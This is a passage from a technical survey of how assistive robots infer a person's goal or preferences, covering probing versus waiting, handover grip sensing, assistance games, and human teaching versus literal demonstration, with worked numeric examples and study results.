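πᵢ gives the probability of each next action if the person has goal i, averaged over the different ways of reaching that goal. D measures the difference between two such distributions. It can be the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no action in common. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold that the designer sets.

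Suppose the possible dishes are a salad, a stew and a smoothie. If all three call for fetching a tomato next, M is 0. If the ingredients are ready and the next step is to put them into a bowl, a pan or a blender, depending on the dish, the next steps differ completely for each of the three pairs of dishes, so M is 3.

Unlike information gain, M does not depend on how likely the robot thinks each goal is. Suppose the robot gives the salad and the stew a probability of 49.5% each and the smoothie 1%. In one state, the salad and the stew require the same action and the smoothie requires a different one. In a second state, the salad requires a different action from the other two. M is 2 in both states, but the person's action gives the robot only 0.08 bits of information in the first, compared with 1 bit in the second.

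Ghose and colleagues regard this independence as an advantage, because a robot that follows its current belief may keep exploring states that will not reveal the true goal. Their view is reasonable when the belief is unreliable, but when the belief is good, M can send the robot to gather information it already has.

The planner looks four moves ahead, with the robot and the person taking turns. To limit computation, it considers only the five most probable actions at each move, which gives at most 625 sequences. It ranks sequences higher if they would be useful for many recipes and would change the robot's belief about the goal, with ten times as much weight on the change in belief. The robot then takes the first action, observes the person's response and plans again.

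In practice, the cooking robot uses a neural network to predict the recipe from a sequence of actions, rather than calculating M directly. The planner compares the prediction for the person's past actions with the prediction for a possible future sequence. This makes the robot closer to one that seeks information gain than the definition of a critical decision point suggests.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, including variants of pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The robot and a simulated person took turns, and a recipe needed 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many more steps each method needed.

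| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using past actions | 0.70 |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian delegation | 11.0 |

Bayesian delegation updates its belief from the person's actions and helps with the recipe it considers most likely, but it does not try to make the person's next action more revealing. It did poorly because the recipes share many steps, so evidence accumulated slowly while the robot fetched things the person did not need. The new method typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle.

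The method for maximising information gain adapted one that Sadigh and colleagues designed for cars. It often chose actions that were too specific, such as fetching an onion when the person was making a smoothie. But it also favoured actions that suited its single most likely recipe, while the new method favoured actions that suited many recipes. Some of the 6.3-step difference may therefore come from hedging between goals rather than from choosing more informative actions.

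The researchers also tested the two parts of their planner separately. A robot that only chose widely useful actions predicted the recipe well but took unnecessary steps, because it avoided committing to any dish. A robot that only tried to change its belief took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted the recipe poorly, even though that part of the planner was meant to reveal the goal. The combination did better than either part alone on every measure.

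The comparison with Bayesian delegation was not quite even, because that method was designed for partners who act at the same time and the researchers let it look only two moves ahead. The simulated people also followed valid recipes exactly. Ghose and colleagues ran two demonstrations on a real robot arm, with one of the researchers as the partner. The new method took one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, while the other methods took seven to ten. The demonstrations show that the planner can run on a real robot, but not how well it would do with someone who didn't know how it worked.

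All these methods assume the goal stays fixed. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who switches recipes partway through. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. If the person seems to be making a salad and then picks up chocolate, the robot adds that action to each subset. If no subset then fits any recipe, the robot infers that the person has changed their mind.

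When a person seems to have changed their mind, the robot keeps some of what it has learned, because some of the earlier work may still be useful, such as chopped vegetables when the person switches from salad to stew. It starts with the full history and removes the actions that appear in the fewest recipes until the rest are consistent with the new action. It then returns to work that is useful for many recipes, so that the person's next actions will show the new goal. Ghose and colleagues report that this robot found the new goal quickly and finished sooner than three alternatives. However, a person who picked up chocolate by mistake, or who was making a dish that was not on the robot's list, could also appear to have changed their mind.

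### Testing a grip by moving

*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) applies information gathering to physical contact, whereas the studies above involve cars, crowds and people working beside a robot. The robot hands an object to a person and must infer whether the person has a firm grip so that it can decide when to let go. It already knows that the person wants the object, so it does not learn a reward or a preference.

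Force alone can be ambiguous. If the robot lowers a mug onto someone's hand, it senses an upward force whether the person is gripping the mug or merely touching it from below. The robot can distinguish the two cases by raising the mug, because only a gripping hand resists the upward movement.

The robot models the vertical force f as a response to the velocity u at which it tries to move:

f = w₁u when moving up, and f = w₂u when moving down

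The two weights describe how strongly the hand resists in each direction. The robot keeps a bell-curve belief about them and updates it by Bayes' rule 200 times a second, using the last 200 measurements. It lets go only if the model predicts, with 99% confidence, that the person can support half the object's weight and can exert 0.5 newtons both upwards and downwards. For a 300-gram mug, half the weight is about 1.5 newtons. A hand underneath could supply that but would fail the test because it can't pull the mug down.

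To choose its next movement, the robot compares 11 positions within 2 centimetres above or below the gripper. It predicts the next quarter of a second for each, then picks the one with the highest information gain after subtracting a small penalty for distance. This is easier than predicting a driver's response because, in this model, the uncertainty about the weights depends only on how the robot has moved, not on the forces it felt. The robot can therefore calculate the gain from a planned movement before making it.

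For example, suppose the precision of each weight (one divided by its variance) starts at 1, and each movement adds 9 to the precision for its direction. After three downward movements, the precision is 1 for up and 28 for down. Another downward movement would gain 0.20 bits of information, while an upward one would gain 1.66, so the robot moves up, the direction it knows least about.

Twelve people tested this method and two simpler ones with 30 rigid objects. Each person received ten objects with each method, for a total of 120 handovers per method. The participants wore blindfolds so that they could not see the robot's mistakes and compensate for them. Three experts, who did not know which method the robot was using, judged from video whether the person had a firm grip when the robot let go.

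| When the robot lets go | Success | Workload | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After probing detects a firm grip | 97.5% | 34.6 | 63.5 |
| When the force exceeds 1 newton | 67.5% | 28.9 | 67.9 |
| When the person takes most of the weight | 65.0% | 39.3 | 56.5 |

Workload and usability are scored from 0 to 100, and lower workload and higher usability are better. The success rates correspond to 117, 81 and 78 of the 120 handovers. The force threshold often released an object as soon as it touched the person's hand. The weight threshold dropped light objects early and sometimes failed to release heavy ones, because it relied on people to lift the object deliberately.

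The probing robot succeeded much more often, but people gave slightly better ratings to the robot with the force threshold, which let go too early in about a third of its handovers. Li and colleagues consider the ratings comparable across the methods. One participant said the probing robot sometimes took too long to check, and the researchers acknowledge that probing may slightly prolong a handover.

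The robot probes only up and down, so it can mistake friction from a strong sideways push for resistance to vertical movement. A similar probing movement might help a robot distinguish a deliberate correction from an accidental bump, for which the methods in earlier sections relied on cameras and other sensors. But Li and colleagues tested only handovers, and a person correcting a robot's path may push from one side without gripping anything.

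## When is learning worth a cost to the task?

A robot that probes gives up some progress on its task now for information it may use later. Researchers disagree about how often this is worthwhile when the information comes from a person.

### Why some robots never probe

Javdani and colleagues chose QMDP for shared autonomy partly because it does not probe, meaning it does not act just to gather information. They expect a person who is steering to give input all the time, so the robot can learn the goal without probing. They think a robot that treats the person as a source of answers to its questions would probably be frustrating. QMDP is also quick to compute, so the robot can react to each input immediately. In the longer version of the paper, they add that QMDP never opposes the person just to gather information.

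A planner that probes also depends more on its model of the person, because it must predict how the person will respond before it can choose a probe. Javdani and colleagues' planner assumes that the person will stop giving input and the robot will finish alone, so it needs a model of the person to interpret their inputs but not to plan its own movements. The researchers consider this a protection against modelling errors.

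Their studies did not test whether probing frustrates people. The people who complained about losing control were using a robot that never probed. One said it "did things that I was not expecting". If unexpected help bothers people, an unexpected test might bother them more, but that is a guess. The handover study in the last section gives more direct evidence, since people rated the probing robot slightly below a less reliable one.

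### When the person says little

Lauri and colleagues give two examples in which gathering information speeds up the whole task. A self-driving car may slow down at a junction without traffic lights to see what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and then get through sooner. A robot arm pushing an irregular object may use its first few pushes to find the centre of mass, which makes the later pushes more effective.

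Neither robot could count on getting this information by waiting, and a robot working with a person may not be able to either. Someone watching an arm carry a mug touches the arm only when something looks wrong, and with the update rule in that example, the robot learns nothing between touches. A person with a joystick gives input far more often, but that input can be ambiguous, as when they steer forwards and both cups are ahead.

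The two-shelf example shows how much this matters. Until now, waiting revealed nothing. Suppose instead that each wait, which still has a penalty of 0.5, reveals the right shelf with probability p, because the person may nudge the mug without being prompted. If V is the value of waiting until the robot knows the shelf, then:

V = −0.5 + p × 10 + (1 − p) × V

This gives V = 10 − 0.5/p, since the robot waits 1/p times on average. A probe is still worth 9 and an immediate guess is worth 5.

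| Chance that a wait reveals the shelf | Average number of waits | Value of waiting | Best action | Loss if the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 9.4 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 | Wait or probe | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | Probe | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Probe | 4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | Probe | 9 |

Probing is better than waiting when p is below 0.5. When p is below 0.1, even guessing is better than waiting. QMDP scores waiting at 9.5 whatever p is, so it waits in every row.

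Javdani and colleagues' argument therefore holds when useful evidence arrives quickly. It probably arrives quickly when a person steers with a joystick, once the arm reaches a place where different goals call for different movements. The argument is less convincing when a person touches the robot only occasionally.

The break-even point also depends on how reliable the probe is. If a probe reveals the shelf only with probability q, the robot may have to repeat it, and probing is worth 10 − 1/q. Probing then beats waiting only when p is below q/2. For a probe that works 60% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

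### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If the wrong shelf were loose, a mug placed there would fall and break, and the reward would be −100 instead of 0. An immediate guess would then be worth −45. The values of waiting and probing wouldn't change, because either way the robot knows the right shelf before it puts the mug down. The risk of an irreversible mistake is therefore a strong reason to learn before acting, but it doesn't by itself favour probing over waiting.

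If a wrong guess is easy to fix, the robot may not need to probe or wait. Suppose the person can have the mug moved to the other shelf for a penalty of 1. Guessing is then worth 9.5 on average, more than probing and at least as much as waiting. The mug-carrying robot does something similar when it acts on its current estimate and lets the person correct it.

When each observation is unreliable, it is also worth collecting more evidence if a mistake would be serious. In the earlier tiger example, where the wrong door earned 0, the best policy was to open a door after one sound. Lauri and colleagues' version differs only in that the tiger's door earns −100. In a single round, the best policy is then to listen until one side has three more sounds than the other. This takes 4.2 listens on average and earns 5.2, whereas opening a door after one sound would earn −7.5. QMDP follows the best policy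 here because listening is the only way it can delay opening a door.

### A guarantee for helping without probing

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, studied how well an assistant can help someone whose goal it doesn't know. In their basic model, a **hidden-goal MDP**, the person and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the whole situation and everything the person does, but not the person's goal, which stays the same throughout.

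This is much simpler than a general POMDP, but finding the best action is still PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. It is hard because the person's behaviour in the model can be as complicated as any random environment. In the hard cases Fern and Tadepalli use in their proof, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They call these cases pathological and look for conditions that rule them out.

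In their restricted model, the assistant offers help with one action before each of the person's moves, for example by opening a door the person may want to walk through. If that action suits the person's goal, the person takes it and the assistant earns 1. Otherwise the person does something else and loses nothing. Finding the best offer is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a simple greedy rule comes with a guarantee. Under this rule, the assistant lists the goals consistent with the person's actions so far and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities.

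The person would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal, so regret here is the number of rejected offers. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, and the assistant offers help with the action that suits the most of them. If that action suits four or more goals and the person rejects the offer, the assistant can rule those goals out. If it suits only three, the action the person takes instead also suits at most three, so the assistant can rule out the rest. Each rejection therefore rules out at least half the remaining goals, so the assistant makes at most three bad offers, however long the task lasts.

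In general, the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the initial belief. This entropy is 3 bits for eight equally likely goals and 0.47 bits for two goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the assistant's initial probabilities are wrong, the bound grows with the size of the error. An assistant that treats n goals as equally likely still has at most log₂ n offers rejected.

The greedy assistant never makes a less promising offer in order to learn more, yet it learns from every rejection. The theorem therefore supports robots that help without probing, if these conditions hold:

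- The person is competent enough without help that their actions are evidence of the goal.
- The person accepts any help that suits the goal.
- Unsuitable help does no harm.

A robot arm does not meet the last condition, because if it moves towards the wrong cup, someone has to move it back. In the shelf example, the two goals are equally likely, so the greedy rule makes at most one bad offer. This is an excellent result if the robot can propose a shelf and the person can refuse, but if making an offer means putting the mug down for good, that one mistake loses all 10.

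The proof also requires that the person never act against their own goal, since a single mistake could make the assistant rule out the correct goal. The noisily rational people in earlier sections do make such mistakes. Fern and Tadepalli had no similar guarantee for hidden-goal problems in general. They think the restricted model suits software such as autocomplete, where the user has the final say and can easily ignore a bad suggestion.

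### The bottle study

Javdani and colleagues (2015) also state that QMDP has performed about as well as methods that gather information deliberately, citing experiments in Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa (2014), *Pre- and Post-Contact Policy Decomposition for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*. In that study, a robot used contact sensors to push an object into its grasp. The new planner grasped the object faster and more often than a baseline policy. The baseline was QMDP, according to the journal version of the same title (Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa, 2016). The study's main result therefore contradicts the claim that Javdani and colleagues cite it to support.

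A follow-up, *Configuration Lattices for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* by Koval, Hsu and colleagues, explains why QMDP did badly. A simulated robot had to push a bottle into its palm, but was unsure of the bottle's position by about 10 centimetres in one direction. Its fingertip sensors detected only whether they were touching something. The QMDP robot pushed straight ahead without finding the bottle first and succeeded less than 30% of the time. Planners that could gather information moved the hand sideways until the bottle touched a fingertip, then pushed it into the palm. The best of them succeeded more than 90% of the time on four table layouts.

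The follow-up says that QMDP performs well where information is easy to gather. One of its two citations for this is Javdani and colleagues' 2015 paper, which compared QMDP with blending, not with an information-gathering planner. The longer version of that paper makes the same narrower claim, again citing the 2014 study. The claim is plausible, and the shelf calculation supports it, but the bottle experiments show only what happens when information is hard to get.

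The bottle experiments don't settle the question for people either. A bottle never touches a sensor unless the robot moves, so p is zero and one would expect QMDP to fail, whereas a person may push the arm at any moment. Sweeping a hand from side to side to find a bottle also doesn't change how the bottle responds next time, but a person might mind such movements and respond differently afterward. The experiments are therefore a better guide to a person who has stopped giving input than to one who is steering.

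Planning to gather information can also be slow. The most successful planner took up to 2.4 seconds to choose an action, and it was slowest at the start, when the robot most needed information. Another planner computed its policy beforehand in ten minutes and then needed only 218 microseconds per action, although it didn't plan around obstacles. Planning in advance worked because the bottle's movement depended only on its position relative to the hand. It would be much harder with a person whose objective involves many weights and who responds to the whole motion of the arm.

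### Putting a price on information

A designer who gives a robot an information bonus has to choose its weight, λ, and the right value can change during a task.

Suppose there is an even chance that the robot is carrying the mug at the wrong height, which incurs a penalty of 0.6 per step, and the person will not correct it. A probe with a penalty of 1 would reveal the right height. Without the probe, the average penalty is 0.3 per step, so probing is worthwhile only if at least four steps remain. The probe always provides 1 bit, but that bit is worth 3 with ten steps left and 0.6 with two, so a fixed λ can't match both values.

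The value of a probe also depends on where the designer thinks the task ends. If the robot will carry the same person's mug every morning, a probe on the last step of today's trip could still be worthwhile because it could improve later trips. The designer has to decide whether that improvement justifies making the person put up with the probe.

Koval, Hsu and colleagues did not use λ. Their robot received a reward of −1 for each step that the bottle was outside the goal region in its palm. Searching sideways took some steps but saved more later, so planners that looked far enough ahead searched this way without a bonus.

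### What a probe costs the person

The penalty of 1 for probing the shelves stands for several things that are hard to measure. One is the effort the person must make to respond when the robot moves the mug to see whether they will pull it back.

Safety also matters, especially when the robot is close to a person. Javdani and colleagues cite research by Arai and others in which people felt considerable mental strain when a robot moved too close or too quickly. Larger probing movements often reveal more about the person, as with the car nudging into a driver's lane, so the most informative movement may also be the most alarming.

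Probing can also make a robot harder to predict. Dragan describes robots that choose their first movements so that a person can tell what they will do next, even if the route is less efficient. User studies suggested that people found it easier to coordinate with these robots. A probe is likely to have the opposite effect, because the robot's next movement depends on how the person responds. A person who sees the arm move towards the left shelf may reasonably think the robot has already chosen that shelf.

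The robot may also misread the person. Suppose it moves the mug towards the left-hand shelf and expects the person to resist 90% of the time if they want the right-hand shelf, but only 10% of the time if they want the left. It predicts that probing and acting on the response will earn 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, compared with 5 for guessing. But if this person steadies the mug against any sudden movement, the robot will feel resistance whichever shelf they want. It becomes 90% sure of the right-hand shelf but is correct only half the time, so it earns 4 on average, less than it would by guessing. If it repeats the probe and feels the same resistance, it becomes almost 99% sure, even though neither probe has given it any information about which shelf the person wants.

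Even with an imperfect model, the robot does better in this example by probing than by guessing, as long as the person responds as expected more than 60% of the time. But a planner that searches for the most revealing probe will favour movements for which its model predicts very different responses, including any for which the model overestimates the difference.

Ignoring part of the surroundings can have a similar effect. Two of the planners in the bottle study gathered information but ignored obstacles on the table. In two of the four layouts, they hit the obstacles so soon that they did worse than QMDP, which did not search for the bottle.

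### Finishing the task without knowing the goal

Learning what a person wants and completing the task do not always go together. In Losey and colleagues' study, the one-feature rule produced better weights on the harder task without significantly lowering the regret of the arm's motion. By contrast, in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026) report that the arm often completed the task even though it had learned little about what the user wanted.

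In the **active inference** framework, an agent keeps probabilistic beliefs and acts both to reduce its uncertainty and to bring about outcomes it prefers. Paterson and colleagues split these jobs between two programs. The first chose a movement to preview based on how much information the user's answer was expected to provide, and a simulated user answered "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". The second then moved the arm, weighting each object by its probability of being a target. The arm didn't carry out the previewed movement, so asking the user never moved it the wrong way.

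Two of the four objects in the workspace were targets, so there were six possible pairs. The arm succeeded if it touched both targets at the same time. The researchers tested arms with three to six links, in 144 trials each, and compared them with arms that knew the targets from the start.

| Links in the arm | Success when told the targets | Success when asking the user | Most probable pair was correct |
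|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| 5 | 97% | 72% | 25% |
| 6 | 95% | 78% | 17% |

Across all trials, the arm succeeded 97.9% of the time when told the targets and 73.4% of the time when it had to ask. Paterson and colleagues think the difficulty of inferring the targets probably explains the gap, but the experiment didn't separate its effect from the effects of the choice of questions or the control of the arm.

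Of the arms that asked questions, the six-link arm succeeded most often, but it identified the right pair no more often than it would have by guessing. Its final belief had an average entropy of 2.45 bits, compared with 2.58 bits if it had learned nothing. This is partly because there was no penalty for touching the wrong objects, so an uncertain arm could try to touch all four. A trial also ended as soon as the arm succeeded, which left no time for further questions. Paterson and colleagues didn't test an arm that ignored the user and tried to touch everything, so it is unclear how much the answers helped.

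The simulation also left out most of the burden of answering questions. In a typical successful trial with six links, the user answered about 50 questions during roughly 1.5 seconds of arm movement. The simulated user answered instantly, but a person who took one second per answer would need about 50 seconds. The simulated user also followed the same response model that the robot used to interpret the answers.

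Touching everything works only if no object is off limits. If one of the four objects had been a laptop that the arm must not touch, the robot would have needed to find out before moving which objects the user wanted.

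## What changes when the person knows the robot is learning?

Most of the methods so far treat a push as a reaction that follows a fixed rule. But someone who realises that a robot arm learns from pushes can push in order to teach it. An exaggerated shove now may make several later corrections unnecessary. The robot then has to judge whether a push shows where the person wants the mug or is meant to teach it something.

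### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, but only the person knows θ. Both know the initial probability of each θ, and each sees what the other does. Under this shared reward, a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should help them get coffee, not want coffee itself. The person's teaching and the robot's learning both help increase the reward, so a designer does not have to add a bonus for either.

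A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot. The person's best action can depend on the robot's current belief b, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains for a turn-taking version, so the person's policy has the form π_H(u_h | x, b; θ). Removing b and fixing the person's policy in advance gives the POMDP for physical interaction. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot can treat a person who acts only on the state and their own objective as part of its environment. The person's pushes then become observations with known probabilities, and the robot is the only one that has to plan.

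This simplification leaves out much of the person's reason for pushing. The Q-value in the observation model is calculated as if the robot will know θ from the next step on, whether or not the person pushes. In the ten-step example, this made lowering the mug now worth 7.3 and waiting a step worth 6.7. If the effort of pushing reduces its value by 1, to 6.3, pushing is slightly worse than waiting, and the noisily rational model gives it a probability of 40%. But suppose the person knows that without a push the robot will keep the mug high for all ten steps, which is worth only 2.0. Pushing is still worth 6.3, and the same model now gives it a probability of almost 99%. If this person doesn't push, they are probably content with the plan.

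To solve the full game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn it into a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator, who chooses the robot's action and a rule that tells the person what to do under each θ. The earlier 2,187 coarse pushes and just two objectives already give about 4.8 million such rules. Malik and colleagues avoid listing them by calculating the person's best action directly, once their planner has decided how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. In a cooking game with three recipes, this reduced the solution time from 394.5 seconds to 0.11. Their method also allows for people who are noisily rational. But no coordinator can program a real person, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, so the solution is the best the pair could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand.

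### Experts and teachers

An **expert** acts to earn the most reward, as though nobody were learning from them. A **teacher** acts to help the robot infer the objective. Dragan writes the difference like this:

Expert: choose the actions that maximise R(θ)

Teacher: choose the actions that maximise b′(θ)

Here θ is the true objective, R is the total reward, and b′(θ) is the probability the robot assigns to θ after watching. Dragan gives the example of a gymnastics coach, who demonstrates a move differently from how they would perform it at the Olympics.

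Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the expert with the teacher on a simulated grid. A simulated person steered for the first half of the task, and then the robot started from a random place and acted alone. On a map with two peaks of high reward, the expert went straight to the higher peak and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that peak's location. The teacher visited both peaks, and the robot's estimate of the reward was much more accurate. Over 500 randomly chosen objectives, the robot had lower regret after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's (p < 0.0001).

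The teacher did best when the robot expected demonstrations to be somewhat noisy. A robot that expects perfect demonstrations predicts the same path for many objectives, so the teacher can't show it which of those objectives is right.

In the game, teaching is worthwhile only if it improves what the robot does later. Suppose a person values paperclips at 0.49 each and staples at 0.51. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot will then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns that staples are more valuable, but not by how much, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. A teacher makes one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that the person values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching lowers the value of what the person makes by 0.02 and raises the value of what the robot makes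 by 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best response to a robot that expects an expert.

To teach the robot to carry the mug low, a person might push it further than they really want. The low path becomes better when the weight on closeness exceeds one third of the weight on shortness. With a learning rate of 0.5, a push that adds 0.6 to closeness raises its weight from 0 to 0.3, and the mug stays high. An exaggerated push that adds 0.8 raises the weight to 0.4 and brings the mug down, if shortness stays the same.

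### A partner who expects to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, consider a robot that knows the person may be teaching it. The **pedagogic** person is still noisily rational, but the Q-value now includes how each action will change the robot's belief. The **pragmatic** robot assumes the person acts this way when it updates its belief with Bayes' rule. Because the person's choices and the robot's interpretation of them depend on each other, the algorithm looks for a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that are consistent.

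In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks they want a salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person does nothing. Someone who wanted a salad and knew that the robot was watching would have chopped spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that the person wants soup. A robot that assumes the person is an expert does not infer this from the same actions.

The table shows how often the simulated pair cooked the right dish out of four. A larger β means the person makes fewer mistakes.

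| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and a robot that expects one | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

These people's behavior matched the model the robot used to interpret them. In their simulated kitchen, Malik and colleagues also tested people whose behavior did not match the robot's model. The person and robot made the right recipe over 90% of the time when the person taught. When the person did not teach, success fell to about 70% if they were otherwise rational and about 40% if they were not. A small pilot with real people gave some encouraging signs that people do teach, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

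A teacher and a learner also need to share a convention for what signals mean. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the red object works just as well if both sides expect it. A push has a more obvious meaning because it moves the arm the way the person is pushing, but one person might push very hard to mean "much lower" and another to mean "I really mean it".

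### Misjudging which kind of person it is

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether mistaking a teacher for an expert does more harm than the reverse. They use **literal** to describe both the expert and a robot that expects one.

Suppose a robot watches someone walk and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal person chooses grass or pavement at random, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

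Now the person walks on the pavement. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a literal robot assigns "allowed" a probability of one third, and a pragmatic robot assigns it zero. If the person is a teacher, the literal robot is only less sure than it could be. If the person is literal and just happened to choose the pavement, the pragmatic robot may be certain of something false, and in this noise-free example no later evidence of the same kind can raise the probability above zero.

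Milli and Dragan prove that the pragmatic robot's mistake is never the less harmful of the two, in any game where both players share a payoff. If U is that payoff, then:

U(pedagogic person, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pragmatic robot)

The left inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person. The middle one holds because teaching a literal robot is at least as good as not teaching it. The right one holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

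They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points, so there were eight possible objectives. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their route, and they often made detours or loops over safe tiles to show that those tiles were safe.

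As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who were not. But with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference was not significant. One reason may be that some of them did not follow the pedagogic model, which the pragmatic robot assumes. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were not teaching, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

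The pragmatic robot did no better with a mixture of the two models, even though the mixture predicted people's moves far more accurately. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example that carries over to the mug. Suppose a robot sees three pushes from people who want the mug low, two straight down and one diagonal, and six from people avoiding a laptop, two diagonal and four sideways. Under a model that matches these frequencies exactly, a diagonal push is equally likely for both objectives, so the robot can't tell from it which objective the person has. A less accurate model that makes diagonal pushes twice as likely from people avoiding the laptop leads the robot to favour the right objective for two of the three diagonal pushes. This helps only because the robot started by treating the objectives as equally common, when six of the nine pushes came from people avoiding the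 laptop, so the two errors partly cancel out.

The theorem does not establish which kind of person a robot will meet. If nearly everyone taught as the model predicts, a pragmatic robot would be better. Evidence from real people gives reason to be cautious about that assumption, though it comes from routes on a screen rather than pushes on an arm. The mug robot's update rule is literal in this sense, because it treats each push as a step towards a better path without modelling why the person chose it. Milli and Dragan suggest that such simple robots may be better in practice if people find them easier to teach.

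### Newer games and physical contact

Researchers now often call these games **assistance games**. Of the 2026 results, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* is closest to physical interaction, because its robot sees the person's action before choosing its own, much as an arm senses a push before responding. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game that the pair plays many times, with a new private preference each time. It gives efficient algorithms with which both sides can learn near-optimal policies. This is relevant to how a person and a robot might come to agree on what a hard push means, but each player acts only once per round, whereas a real push changes where the arm will be at the next push.

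In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the person and the robot each have a private goal, and the robot does not know how the person makes decisions. They take turns building something, so the robot never has to separate two forces on the same object. Ghose and colleagues also tested their method on hide-and-seek, where neither player sees everything, but the players compete at a distance. These games help show what a person and a robot can infer from each other, but not how people teach by pushing.

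### Feeling the robot's plan

Teaching is easier when the teacher can tell what the learner has understood. A robot arm can show what it has learned through how hard it pushes back, so Losey and colleagues keep some resistance in the arm while a person corrects it.

In the earlier spring example, the arm pushes up with 10 newtons when a person holds the mug 5 centimetres below the planned path. If the robot then lowers its plan by 4 centimetres, the gap shrinks to 1 centimetre and the force to 2 newtons, so the person can feel that the plan is nearly right. If it lowers its plan by 7 centimetres instead, the arm pulls the hand down with 4 newtons, and the person knows the robot has overshot.

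The robot also learns from this force. While the person holds the arm still, their push equals the arm's resistance, so as the plan approaches the hand, the push weakens and the updates become smaller. But the person can feel only where the plan is at that moment. Someone who feels no resistance at the cabinet can't tell whether the arm will cross the laptop later. This may be one reason people did not find the learning robot significantly more predictable than one that sprang back.

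A robot can reveal more of its plan through the way it moves. Dragan models the person as using Bayes' rule to infer the robot's goal from its motion. The robot then picks the motion that gives its true goal the highest probability, just as a human teacher does for θ. For example, an arm reaching for the bottle on the right swings further right than it needs to. In a study, people identified the robot's goal sooner when it moved this way. The timing of a motion can also suggest how confident the robot is.

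After a correction, the mug robot could lower the arm a little more than necessary to show that it had understood. A person who thought this was a mistake might push the arm back up, and a robot that took the push literally would then learn the opposite of what the person wanted. Dragan does not report testing such motions on a robot that was also learning from pushes.

### When the robot only seems to learn

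Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, look at what happens when people's beliefs about a robot's learning are wrong. They classify robots by how closely learning follows teaching:

| Coupling | When the robot learns |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Singular | Once, after all the teaching |
| Iterative | After each attempt or part of the task |
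| Step | Continuously |

They started with 195 papers from a survey's reference list and kept the 20 that met their criteria. For each, they compared when the robot learned with when it would have appeared to learn.

In some studies the robot learned nothing, but its gaze and scripted responses made it look attentive. People still tried to teach it by changing their demonstrations, exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing. When a robot learned only after the teaching had finished, people often gave it repetitive demonstrations because they couldn't see what it still needed. In another study, a robot that moved to a new position between demonstrations led people to care more about varying them.

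None of the 20 papers described a robot with true step coupling. The closest was a robot whose gaze made it seem to learn continuously when it was not learning at all. Dallas and colleagues do not present their work as a systematic review, and they inferred what teachers perceived from how each robot displayed its learning. Their findings are therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

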